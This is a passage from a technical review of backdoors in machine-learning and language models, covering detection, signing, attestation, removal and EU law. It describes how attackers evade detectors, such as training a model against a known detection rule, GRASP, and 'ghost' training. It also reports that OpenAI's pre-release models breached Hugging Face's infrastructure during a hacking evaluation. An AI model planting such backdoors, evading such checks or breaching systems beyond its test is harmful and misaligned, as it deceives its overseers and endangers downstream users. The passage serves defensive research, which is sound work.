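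These defences are possible because the trigger is random, so their guarantees don't cover attackers who choose the trigger themselves, as they often do in practice. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that undetectable backdoors would be too easy to plant if the attacker in their game could choose the trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors, including undetectable ones, without first looking for them, just as people wash their hands without checking them for germs.

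They start from a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo a fixed number, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the results. The u cancels out. The chance of an error in at least one of the three calculations is at most about 45%, so the user repeats the procedure with new values of u and takes the most common answer. The program never has to add x and y directly, so an error on that pair doesn't affect the answer.

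This technique works because addition has a regular structure. To apply it to a model, the correct answers must also have some structure, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give methods for three such cases. All three methods use only queries to the suspect model, which must be accurate on average.

| The correct answers are close to | Inputs | What the defender obtains |
|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree | Uniformly random strings of bits | A complete clean model |
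| A linear function | Uniformly random points in a bounded convex region | A clean answer for one input at a time |
| A polynomial of low degree | Uniformly random points in a bounded convex region | A clean answer for one input at a time |

For a linear function, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input, queries the model at both and extrapolates from the two answers to the original input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional wrong answers. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of dimensions n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes more examples as n grows. But extrapolation magnifies small errors. In the basic version with n = 100, the model must be accurate to within 0.0005 on most inputs for the clean answer to be accurate to within 1. For polynomials, the errors grow much faster with the degree.

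A Fourier-heavy function is a weighted sum of parities in which no nonzero weight is tiny. A parity records whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. A backdoor in an accurate model can shift these weights only slightly, so it can't hide a parity that matters or make an irrelevant one appear to matter. The defender queries the model to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from trusted data, so the attacker has almost no influence on the resulting model.

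The 2022 paper proposed a different remedy, randomized smoothing, which averages the model's answers over inputs close to a given input. It works only if the defender knows roughly how far the attacker will move an input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues object that an attacker can corrupt all the answers around a chosen input without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy. Their own methods avoid this problem by querying the model at points spread across the whole range of inputs.

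They also proved that no method of this kind can work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the defender learns no more from querying the suspect model than from fresh examples, and might as well train a new model. Photographs are not uniformly random points, and "stop sign" is not close to a linear function of the pixels, so the guarantees above don't extend to the road-sign classifier, and still less to a language model.

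## Finding a hidden change

If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient detector can catch every possible backdoor. But most backdoors that researchers have planted in language models involve no cryptography, and many leave traces. The methods available to a defender depend on whether they can only query the model or also have its weights, a trusted copy or the training data.

### Queries alone

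A customer who uses a model over the internet can only send inputs and read outputs. Random tests almost never contain a well-chosen trigger, so the customer has to look for side effects of the backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a side effect that Pang and co-workers found. The tester fills a prompt with examples, a few of which pair a newly invented trigger with an odd answer. A clean model follows the majority of the examples, but a backdoored model tends to pick up the new trigger from the few that contain it, because training has already taught it to react to this kind of signal.

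A defender can also check each input before the model sees it. The ONION method uses a small language model to measure how much more natural a sentence becomes when a word is removed. It cut the success of five attacks on older text classifiers by more than 40% on average, while accuracy fell by about 1%. ONION relies on the trigger looking out of place, so it would probably miss a trigger such as a company name in a file path.

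### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has the model's weights can use gradients to search for the trigger. For an image classifier, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the model put pictures of all kinds into one category, such as "speed limit", and repeats this for every other category. A category that needs a much smaller patch than the rest is suspicious.

Triggers are harder to find in text. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who knew which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but had no clean copy of the model and no training data. Three gradient-based methods never recovered the planted trigger, though they found other strings that made the model misbehave.

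Trying tokens one at a time worked better. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 tokens on roughly 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But they had added the trigger to the list themselves, so the result shows only that a defender who happened to try the right token would often notice it. Longer triggers soon make this kind of search impractical, because testing single tokens takes 3.6 million queries and testing every ordered pair would take about 86 billion. A list of tokens doesn't help if the trigger is a topic, as in one of the attacks, where the model wrote negatively about a certain public figure whenever he came up.

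The defender also has to tell planted triggers from accidental ones. When Qwen3-4B had to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first place in that ranking was not evidence that it had been planted. Hughes and colleagues found a second measurement that helps. It measures how strongly the input affects the way the model's refusal depends on its weights. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, and the value falls below 80% of its level without the trigger. For most accidental strings, the value stays above that threshold.

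### Scanners under independent test

The most thorough independent evaluation comes from TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Several teams built detectors, and separate test teams, including one from NIST, ran them on models the builders had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results as an AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The paper lists trigger-reconstruction results for 17 rounds, and the best method scored above 0.9 in 15 of them.

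In the main round on language models, several detectors scored a perfect 1. One of them, BAIT, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. Poisoned training links the words of a fixed payload so tightly that a model given the first word tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of the response to many different prompts, and checks whether the model continues with the same text and with unusual confidence.

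The testers then ran the four best detectors on 12 more models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The scores varied widely, and the worst was no better than guessing. In a similar test on smaller question-answering models, the median score fell by less than 0.05, so a weak backdoor isn't always harder to find.

Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" for which traditional detection methods are obsolete. Those scores came from a round in which the backdoors had fixed triggers and payloads, and the program never tested agents or models above about seven billion parameters.

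### Reading the weights

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that ordinary malware scanners look for malicious code, which backdoored weights don't contain. Other tools look for unusual patterns in the weights, which can be much faster than running the model thousands of times.

Sometimes a defender can identify the trigger from the model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, wrote a rule that ranks every token in the vocabulary using only the weights, and fixed the rule before testing it on new backdoors. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The test used two small models, with about 360 million parameters each.

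Zeng and colleagues studied how to detect Lazarus, their own attack, which overwrites one dormant neuron for each token of the payload. They used 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints and gave the detectors no clean copy for comparison. Their best detector combines five measurements of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer. Two measure whether a neuron's three sets of weights are unusually large or small for the layer, an idea they got by studying how AI agents recognized the edits. The other three are based on the attack's design and measure whether a neuron's gate and "up" weights point the same way, whether its "down" weights point towards a particular token, and whether those "down" weights are unusually large.

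The detector was fitted to 151 of the checkpoints and tested on the other 66. It correctly flagged 32 of the 35 edited ones (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean checkpoints in the test, the true false positive rate could be from about 2% to 26%. The test was also fairly easy, because the 114 edited checkpoints are variants of only three base models, so the fitting data included close relatives of the edited checkpoints in the test.

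Zeng and colleagues also asked two AI models to audit all 217 checkpoints. Each audit was a fresh session with one checkpoint, a two-hour limit and no information about the attack.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (73%) | 0 | 31 (27%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1%) | 0 | 102 (99%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56%) | 47 (41%) | 3 (3%) |
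| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (2%) | 96 (93%) | 5 (5%) |

GPT-6 Astra's alarms are informative, but it never declared a checkpoint clean, so an owner can't use it to approve a model. Claude Opus 5.5 does approve checkpoints, but 47 of those it approved had been edited. If one model in 1,000 is edited, approval by Claude Opus 5.5 lowers the chance that a model is edited only to about 1 in 2,300.

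Dabholkar and colleagues had a better result with backdoors that AI agents had edited into image-reading models. Another agent, which could read the weights but not run the model, flagged every backdoored model and no clean one. It noticed that a few layers had unusually large weights while the layers around them were smooth, and that some weights favoured one output, such as "Safe". But there were only seven backdoored models, made from five base models, and the paper doesn't report how many clean ones the agent saw. Even with seven out of seven detected, the true detection rate could be as low as about 65%. If the clean models were the five originals, the false positive rate could be as high as 45%.

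Several groups have tried to detect backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download and merge into a base model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) calibrated a detector on 400 harmless adapters for each of three base models, and the detector perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones in the paper's own tests. The paper leaves attackers who try to evade the detector to future work. In November 2026, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* announced a two-stage method for catching backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so its account needs independent confirmation.

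### Watching the activations

A defender who fails to find a backdoor in advance may still detect it when it is triggered. The test teams in TrojAI compared the average feature vectors of triggered and ordinary inputs in 40 language models. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new input whose feature vector extends far along it is probably triggered. For a typical backdoor, the best layer gave an AUC of 0.99, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth layer. Detection was weaker, with an average AUC of 0.87, when the training examples had put the payload at a random place after the trigger instead of directly after it.

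The testers needed triggered examples to find the direction, and a real defender doesn't have any. *LoRAScan* (2026) looks for a more general sign, a sudden spike in an adapter's activations, and rejects prompts that cause one. Its tests covered 75 adapters with five kinds of attack, including one whose trigger has several parts that must appear in the right order. A monitor like this must run on every input, so even a low false positive rate would block many legitimate requests.

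### Comparing with a trusted copy

Comparing a file with the developer's original catches any change, but a fine-tuned or quantized checkpoint will differ from the original even if no one has tampered with it. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing such a checkpoint with the base model that its uploader names. Legitimate fine-tuning and quantization make small changes to very many weights. An edit like Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons, so those neurons should stand out when all the neurons are sorted by how much they changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also uses such differences to look for backdoors. A backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning data may be much harder to find, because its changes may be spread as widely as the legitimate ones.

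A defender who has a clean model with the same training history can also compare the two models' behaviour. The backdoored models in *ToxScreen* scored about the same as the clean ones on three general benchmarks, but their scores differed by up to 10% on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Their TruthfulQA scores were lower when the backdoor stopped refusals and higher when it changed the tone of the answers.

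A defender who has no clean copy can make a rough substitute. One of the more successful methods in TrojAI was to train several "student" models to imitate the suspect model on ordinary data. The students have little chance to learn a backdoor that ordinary data never sets off, so the defender can use a statistical test to look for differences between them and the suspect model.

### Searching the training data

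A defender can search the training data for poison by running the trained model on it and comparing the feature vectors within each category. If the "speed limit" category contains both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square, the vectors may fall into two clusters. Zeng and colleagues point out that such methods are useless against a direct edit to the model, which leaves the data unchanged.

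Some training data may be recoverable even after the dataset is gone, because language models memorize parts of their training text. Hughes and colleagues report that Bullwinkel and co-workers extracted poisoned examples directly from a model. The extraction method assumes a single fixed trigger phrase at the start of the prompt.

### Most alarms are false

A detection rate of 91.4% sounds high, but most models are clean, and this changes what an alarm means. Let π be the share of models that someone has tampered with, T the detection rate and F the false positive rate. The probability that an alarm is right is

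πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Suppose a model hub scans 100,000 models, 100 of which contain a backdoor. At the rates reported in the Lazarus study, the detector would catch 91 of them but also flag 9,690 clean models, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged models would contain a backdoor.

| Test | Tampered models flagged (of 100) | Clean models flagged (of 99,900) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
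| Lazarus detector | 91 | 9,690 | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra's audit | 73 | 970 | 7% |
| Lazarus detector, then an independent test just as good | 84 | 940 | 8% |
| Lazarus detector, then GPT-6 Astra's audit, if independent | 67 | 94 | 41% |
| Exact comparison with a trusted copy | 100 | 0 | 100% |

Checking each alarm with a second test removes most of the false alarms but misses more backdoors. The second test also has to be independent, meaning that a clean model that sets off a false alarm on the first test is no more likely than other clean models to set one off on the second. The Lazarus detector and an AI auditor probably aren't independent, since part of the detector imitates what the auditors look for, and a clean model with a few strange neurons could set off both. If the second test were as good as the first but repeated half of the first test's false alarms, only 1.7% of the remaining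 alarms would be correct.

The last row applies only to files that should match the original exactly. For a fine-tuned model, the defender has to judge whether the differences look harmless. Even if this comparison cleared 99% of the falsely flagged models and none of the tampered ones, about 97 false alarms would remain alongside the 91 correct ones. Human experts could manage to examine that many.

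Nobody knows what share of models have been tampered with. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. However, the scan looked for poisoned templates and hidden programs, not edited weights. If edited weights were as rare, only about 1 in 70,000 of the Lazarus detector's alarms would be correct. The share is presumably higher among models from unknown uploaders. If one model in ten were tampered with, about half of the alarms would be correct.

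If one model in 1,000 has been tampered with, a detector's false positive rate would have to be below 0.1% for half of its alarms to be right. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is this low, its developers would have to run it on more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, but the Lazarus study tested its detector on 31.

### Attackers who know the detector

All these figures apply only to attackers who ignore the detector. An attacker with a copy of it can test a backdoored model before publishing it. The Lazarus detector missed about one edited checkpoint in 12, so an attacker who made a dozen sufficiently different versions could expect one to pass, and making them would take little effort.

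Attackers can also train a model to evade a known test. Khilar did this with eight models, penalizing them during training whenever the rule would have exposed the trigger. The rule no longer ranked the trigger first overall, although the trigger still ranked first at some single place in each model. The rule's choice between these places depended partly on the size of the weights, which an attacker can adjust. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack that changes how a model responds to inputs close to the trigger. Gradient-based searches then fail to find the trigger, and the backdoor works as well as before.

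Making a backdoor harder to detect can also make it less effective. Hughes and colleagues tried "ghost" training, which keeps the model's feature vectors and outputs on clean inputs close to those of the original model. Backdoors that made the model's answers negative still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding the 8-billion-parameter model, which this training ruined. Backdoors that stopped refusals worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% after ordinary poisoning.

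A detector can miss an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. BAIT relies on the payload continuing by itself once it has started. The refined version of Lazarus penalizes this during training, because stray payloads would give the attack away, so BAIT would probably miss it. The Lazarus detector looks for a few strange neurons in one layer, and a poisoned model may have none. It might even miss other versions of Lazarus. Zeng and colleagues found that an attacker can skip the initial calculation of the weights and start training from the neurons' original values, which still gave success rates of 78% to 98% on two of their three models. Nothing in this method pushes the gate and "up" weights to point the same way, which is one of the signs the detector uses. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector on only one family of edits.

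The TrojAI teams had the same problem for years. Their early detectors for image classifiers often did well in the round they were built for and poorly in the others. Later analysis found that many detectors still worked on a new model architecture but were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the training data, which an attacker can choose freely. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team.

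## Preventing and undoing tampering

Attackers can adapt to detectors, so owners also need defences that don't depend on recognizing a backdoor. Tyukin and colleagues ended their 2021 paper by suggesting narrower layers, pruning, triggers that are hard for attackers to find, and hashing.

### Making the network harder to attack

Narrower layers might make a network harder to attack, because the first two theorems in Tyukin and colleagues' paper show that the attacker's guarantee of success improves exponentially with the dimension of the latent space. Just before release, an owner could convert a wide part of a trained network into an equivalent part with more layers and fewer neurons in each. The converted network would probably run more slowly, because layers have to run one after another. The benefit is doubtful, because the attacker in the MNIST experiments overcame a smaller feature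 space by moving the trigger further from its target.

Pruning removes neurons the network can do without, which leaves an attacker fewer places to hide a new one. The CIFAR-10 network had many such neurons, but Tyukin and colleagues removed them only one at a time, so an owner who prunes many at once has to test the model again. Pruning a large language model would probably still leave many places to hide a neuron, since Zeng and colleagues could silence so many at once. Pruning would also leave in place malicious weights that an attacker had added to a working neuron.

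Making triggers harder to find has the least support. The theorems give weaker guarantees when the attacker's search is inaccurate, so Tyukin and colleagues suggest disguising the gradients that guide the search and adding randomness. They acknowledge that disguised gradients don't always stop an attacker. In their MNIST tests, even inaccurate searches produced working attacks, and the attacks on language models don't need the search.

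Hashing has held up much better. It needs no theorem about latent spaces, because it checks the weights themselves and ignores the model's outputs.

### How a hash exposes a changed weight

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length code. A toy version starts with 1 and goes through the weights in order. At each weight, it multiplies the running total by 37, adds the weight and keeps the last three digits.

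| Weights | Running totals | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 3, 8 | 39, 448, 579, 431 | 431 |
| 2, 6, 3, 8 | 39, 449, 616, 800 | 800 |

With the toy hash, changing one weight from 5 to 6 changes the hash from 431 to 800, even if the model's answers on every test stay the same. But an attacker could easily restore the hash to 431 by also changing the last weight from 8 to 639. A real hash function such as SHA-256 produces a 256-bit code, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same code.

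Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53%. Very large models that change often take more work to hash, because every fine-tuning or quantization requires new hashes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing the model in pieces and then hashing the hashes, so that after a small change the owner only has to recompute the hashes that the change affects.

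A check at startup misses later tampering, such as an intruder editing the weights in memory. Tyukin and colleagues therefore proposed hashing the network continuously while it runs. But an intruder who controls the whole machine could also tamper with the hashing program.

### From hashes to signatures

A hash is useful only if the owner has the right one to compare it with. Someone who can replace a model on a download page can probably replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature solves this, because only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The procedure recommended in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry guide, works as follows:

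1. The producer hashes every file in the release, including the configuration files.
2. The producer lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The producer signs the manifest and publishes the signature with the model.
4. The user checks that the signature is valid and comes from someone they trust.
5. The user hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose the manifest lists the toy model's hash as 431, and a redistributor changes the 5 in the model to a 6. The user now computes a hash of 800, so step 5 fails. If the redistributor also changes the hash in the manifest to 800, the signature no longer matches and step 4 fails.

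A thief who steals the secret key can sign anything. To reduce this risk, a service called Sigstore issues signing certificates that expire quickly.

### Who signs and who checks

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced its software in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the standard.

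The checking of model signatures lags behind signing. Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that operators still had to set up signature checks by hand when they deployed a model. On KServe, a widely used platform for running models, the server often downloads the model after the platform's security checks have finished, so those checks don't cover the weights. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe verify the signature during the download, or compare the files with a hash the operator fixed in advance, and refuse to start if they don't match.

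Provenance records contain more information than a signature on the files. One kind, an AI bill of materials, lists what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and software. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for software inventories, can describe AI models. C2PA, a standard best known for recording the origin of images and video, could also hold a model's manifest. However, the Coalition for Secure AI prefers the OpenSSF format because C2PA does more than model signing needs.

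Many models lack even basic information of this kind. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some models that name no base are original models, but a defender who wants to compare a suspicious checkpoint with its base model often has to guess the base.

A signature on the complete release would also protect templates and configuration files. Arif and colleagues note that public model hubs rarely have such signatures, because people treat these files as code they can freely edit.

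### The quantized copy

People may not run the model that the developer signed. The developer signs the full-precision weights, but many users download a smaller, quantized GGUF file that somebody else made from them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a signature from whoever quantized the model doesn't solve this, because that person could sign a backdoored file. The user has to know that the file came from the signed weights.

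One way to check a quantized model for tampering is to repeat the quantization and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai checked whether 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories gave enough information to do this. For up to 148, the source weights and any calibration data were available. None recorded the full build environment (the compiler, processor and settings).

These details matter because they can affect rounding. Some builds combine a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which rounds once instead of twice, and a tiny difference can change how a block of weights is quantized. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. They exactly reproduced one using only what the model cards disclosed, and seven once they supplied the right rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model. Turning off the combined step made the main quantized formats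 identical on the two kinds of processor they tested, with no measurable loss of quality.

So quantizers could make their files verifiable with little extra effort by using that setting and publishing a fuller record. Until then, users can quantize the signed weights themselves. Neither approach helps if the developer's weights were designed to turn harmful when quantized, because even a correct quantization then produces the harmful model.

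### A signed model can still have a backdoor

A signature shows who signed the files and that nothing in them has changed since, but not that the model was clean when it was signed. The signature will still be valid if the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, or if an employee tampered with the model before it was signed.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication. If somebody edits the weights in between, the files will no longer match the first signature. This works only if that person can't replace the signature, so people who can change the weights shouldn't control the signing keys. A single corrupt employee would then need an accomplice or have to break into the signing system.

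Developers can require a second person to approve every change to the weights, as software companies routinely do for code. This mainly takes staff time. Weights are harder to review than code because a reviewer can't tell what a change does by reading billions of numbers. The reviewer can still check where the change came from, for example by confirming that an approved training run produced exactly this file, and reject any edit without such a history. The supporting evidence comes from experience with software rather than tests on AI models. Approving weight changes also does little against a programmer who tampers with the training code, unless someone reviews that code as well.

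### Proving how a model was trained

An auditor could repeat the training and check whether the result matches. This would expose any edit made after training, but only if the hardware gives exactly reproducible results. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), such audits either expose the developer's data and weights or need as much computing power as the original training. Repeating the training might be acceptable for a short fine-tuning run, but for a leading model it could mean paying twice for the most expensive part of development.

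A zero-knowledge proof would avoid both the repetition and the disclosure. The trainer produces a mathematical proof that each training step followed the agreed program on the agreed data, and the auditor can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights. Producing these proofs is currently very slow. *zkLLMPoT* cites a 2024 system called Kaizen, which took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an old and fairly small image classifier. Tyukin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network took about 39,000 steps to train, so at that rate the proof would take more than 400 days.

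*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes proofs of training as prototypes. They are likely to become practical first for adapters, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), because training an adapter changes only a small set of weights. Proofs that require less computation already exist, but they prove less. One kind leaves out the training steps and certifies only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. Those inputs serve as a validation set, so a stealth attack could pass.

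Even a complete proof of training would cover only the calculation, so it wouldn't reveal poisoned data or a dishonest choice of random numbers.

### Hardware that attests to what it runs

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. Before a customer sends any data, the hardware signs a hash of the software it has loaded, using a key that the customer can trace to the manufacturer. This is called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that extends this protection from the central processor to the graphics processors and the connections between them.

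Microsoft and Google already offered confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 in September 2025, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), although that chip left its own memory and the links between several chips unprotected. NVIDIA's next generation encrypts both. Attestation is quick, taking about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026). The larger slowdown comes while the model is running, because data must be encrypted as it moves between the central and graphics processors. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier studies that identified these transfers as an important source of delay and found higher throughput without the protection.

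Attestation is useful against an intruder who has taken over the host computer and wants to edit the loaded weights. But the check covers the model only if the signed hash includes the weights or the attested software checks them itself. A model that had a backdoor before it was loaded will still pass, and a chip with hidden circuits like HAMLOCK's will also pass because it loads the right software.

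### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

An owner who suspects a model has a backdoor but can't find it could still try to remove it. The surest way is to replace the model with a trusted release, though this loses any fine-tuning done since that release. If there is no trusted release, the owner can try pruning or more training.

The best-known pruning method removes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, then fine-tunes the model to repair any damage. The neurons that Lazarus edits are obvious candidates for pruning, but Zeng and colleagues caution that a particular pruning rule might not remove the payload. One reason for doubt is that the neurons Sutton and colleagues planted in image classifiers survived both pruning and fine-tuning.

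Further training is also an unreliable way to remove backdoors. After clean training, the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues planted still worked between 7% and 76% of the time, depending on the model and on whether the backdoor was designed to persist. Huang and colleagues removed almost all of the original backdoors by planting a second one and training it away, but they tested this only on agents built from one small model.

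Tampering outside the weights is much easier to undo. Düzgün has published a tool that rebuilds a GGUF file with a clean template and no hidden data. It removes the tampering he found on Hugging Face, where five malicious models had been downloaded 2,428 times. The tool leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't remove a backdoor in them.

One attacker uploaded models with a hidden program, then changed the models' templates days later so that their output included instructions to run the program. An owner who had tested the first version and then downloaded the model again would have received the changed version. Requiring downloads to match the tested version's hash would have blocked that update.

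### Limiting what a triggered model can do

If every other defence fails, the damage from a backdoored agent still depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A payload that downloads and runs a script cannot work without network access, and a script that looks for passwords finds nothing if the owner keeps them elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues advise owners to withhold credentials and access to important systems unless the task requires them, and to have a person approve commands before they run.

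These limits work against any backdoor, including one that no detector could find, but they make the agent less useful. An agent that waits for approval at every step saves its owner little time, and a person who approves hundreds of harmless commands a day may stop reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for actions that could do serious harm, and to log the rest. Investigators may also find the trigger in the log, because it records what the agent read just before it misbehaved.

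Restricting a model's permissions doesn't help when the harm comes from the model's answer itself. A content moderation model can wrongly label a picture "safe", and a classifier can misread a road sign, without exceeding their permissions. In such cases, the owner needs an unrelated model or a person to check the answer.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires some protection against tampering, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems used in credit assessment, employment and critical infrastructure, and AI built into products such as medical devices. They must resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components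 used in training (model poisoning).

The article doesn't mention signatures, hashes or any other specific technique. It clearly covers a poisoned dataset or a backdoored base model, and its general duty covers an outsider's edit to the finished weights. An employee who is authorized to change the weights is harder to describe as an "unauthorised third party", but a developer would be unwise to assume that the article excludes attacks by such employees.

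None of this applies yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates set by the EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act. The rules for high-risk systems in the Act's list of uses, such as credit assessment, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The original deadline for the first group was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

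Developers are also waiting for technical standards. Following an officially recognized standard would let them presume they comply with the requirements it covers. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was still a draft when it went out for comment in May 2026. As of October, only a standard on quality management had been published.

### Defences by point of entry

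| Point of entry | Main defence | What can still get through | How to undo or limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Records of where the data came from, and searches of the data | Poison in a trusted source, or in text that looks ordinary | Retrain without the poison; further clean training is unreliable |
| Weights | Signature and hash check just before loading | Any change made before signing | Restore the signed version |
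| Files around the weights | Signature on the whole release; quantizing the model oneself | Weights designed to turn harmful when compressed | Rebuild the file or restore the original template |
| Compiler | A trusted compiler, checked with a second one (diverse double-compiling) | Triggers that exploit an honest compiler's rounding | Recompile, then test the compiled model |
| Hardware | Attestation and protected memory | Circuits hidden in the chip itself | Reload the model, or move it to different hardware |
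| Insider | Separate control of weights and signing keys; a second reviewer | Two insiders working together, or tampering that looks like normal training | Return to an earlier signed version; restrict what the model can do |

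## Whether stealth attacks are unavoidable in complex supply chains

Each way of tampering with an AI system has a defence, but each defence can miss something. Whether this makes stealth attacks inevitable, as the title of a 2021 paper by Tyukin and colleagues describes them, depends on what "inevitable" means. Some versions of the claim have much better support than others.

### What "inevitable" can mean

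Calling stealth attacks "unavoidable" could mean that whatever tests the owner chooses, some change to the system would pass them and still produce the payload when triggered. It could also mean that no defence can rule out such an attack, or that someone will carry one out.

Tyukin and colleagues proved something close to the claim that a stealth attack always exists. That claim alone is almost trivial, because a validation set of 1,000 inputs checks the system's outputs only on those inputs, and an attacker who could change anything could add a rule for one more. Their theorems also show that one neuron is enough and that an attacker who has never seen the tests will probably succeed. The theorems assume that the attacker can write to the model and find a suitable trigger, and that the owner checks only outputs on a fixed set of tests. The paper's title echoes earlier papers that asked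 whether adversarial examples are inevitable, which was also a question about existence.

In their 2021 paper, Tyukin and colleagues recommend several defences, and they argue that their proofs offer "promising options for the development of effective defences" because they show how to build the attack. The paper therefore doesn't support the claim that no defence can work. The cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues come closer to supporting it, but an owner can still control who can change the model, or reject a file of unknown origin.

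Nobody can prove mathematically whether someone will carry out a stealth attack, because that depends on what attackers want and what they can reach. The likelihood also depends on how many systems one counts. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 10,000 organizations independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of suffering a stealth attack this year. At least one attack is then almost certain, with a probability above 99.99%, even though each organization has a 99.9% chance of avoiding one.

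### The supply-chain argument

The range of people who could tamper with a model, from insiders to strangers on a public hub, suggests a broader argument:

1. Many parties handle a modern AI system before and after it reaches its owner.
2. Any one of them can alter it.
3. An alteration can pass the owner's tests.
4. Provenance cannot vouch for every party.
5. Some risk of a stealth attack therefore always remains.

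Someone who runs a quantized model from a public hub depends on the people who wrote the training text, the developer, whoever quantized the model, the hub, the programmers of the inference engine and the makers of the chip. The user could avoid some of these parties by downloading the developer's signed release and quantizing it themselves. That lowers the risk, but they would still depend on the training text and the chip. Renting a model over the internet doesn't shorten the chain, because the vendor has its own suppliers.

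Not every party in a complex supply chain can alter the AI system. Someone who publishes web pages can't edit weights, and a redistributor who changes a signed file will break the signature. But a stealth attack needs only one party with enough access, and an intruder can take over a party's access. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a breach of its production infrastructure (Underhill, 2026, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*). OpenAI then said that its own pre-release models had caused the incident during a test of their hacking abilities (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*). An intruder who gained write access to a hub's stored models could replace files that thousands of people download.

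The theorems and experiments on real models both provide good evidence that an alteration can pass the owner's tests. The argument requires only that some alterations pass, so it is consistent with the fact that many backdoors fail. For example, the 30-billion-parameter models that Zhan and colleagues backdoored lost most of their programming ability. An attacker can also run public benchmarks before releasing anything.

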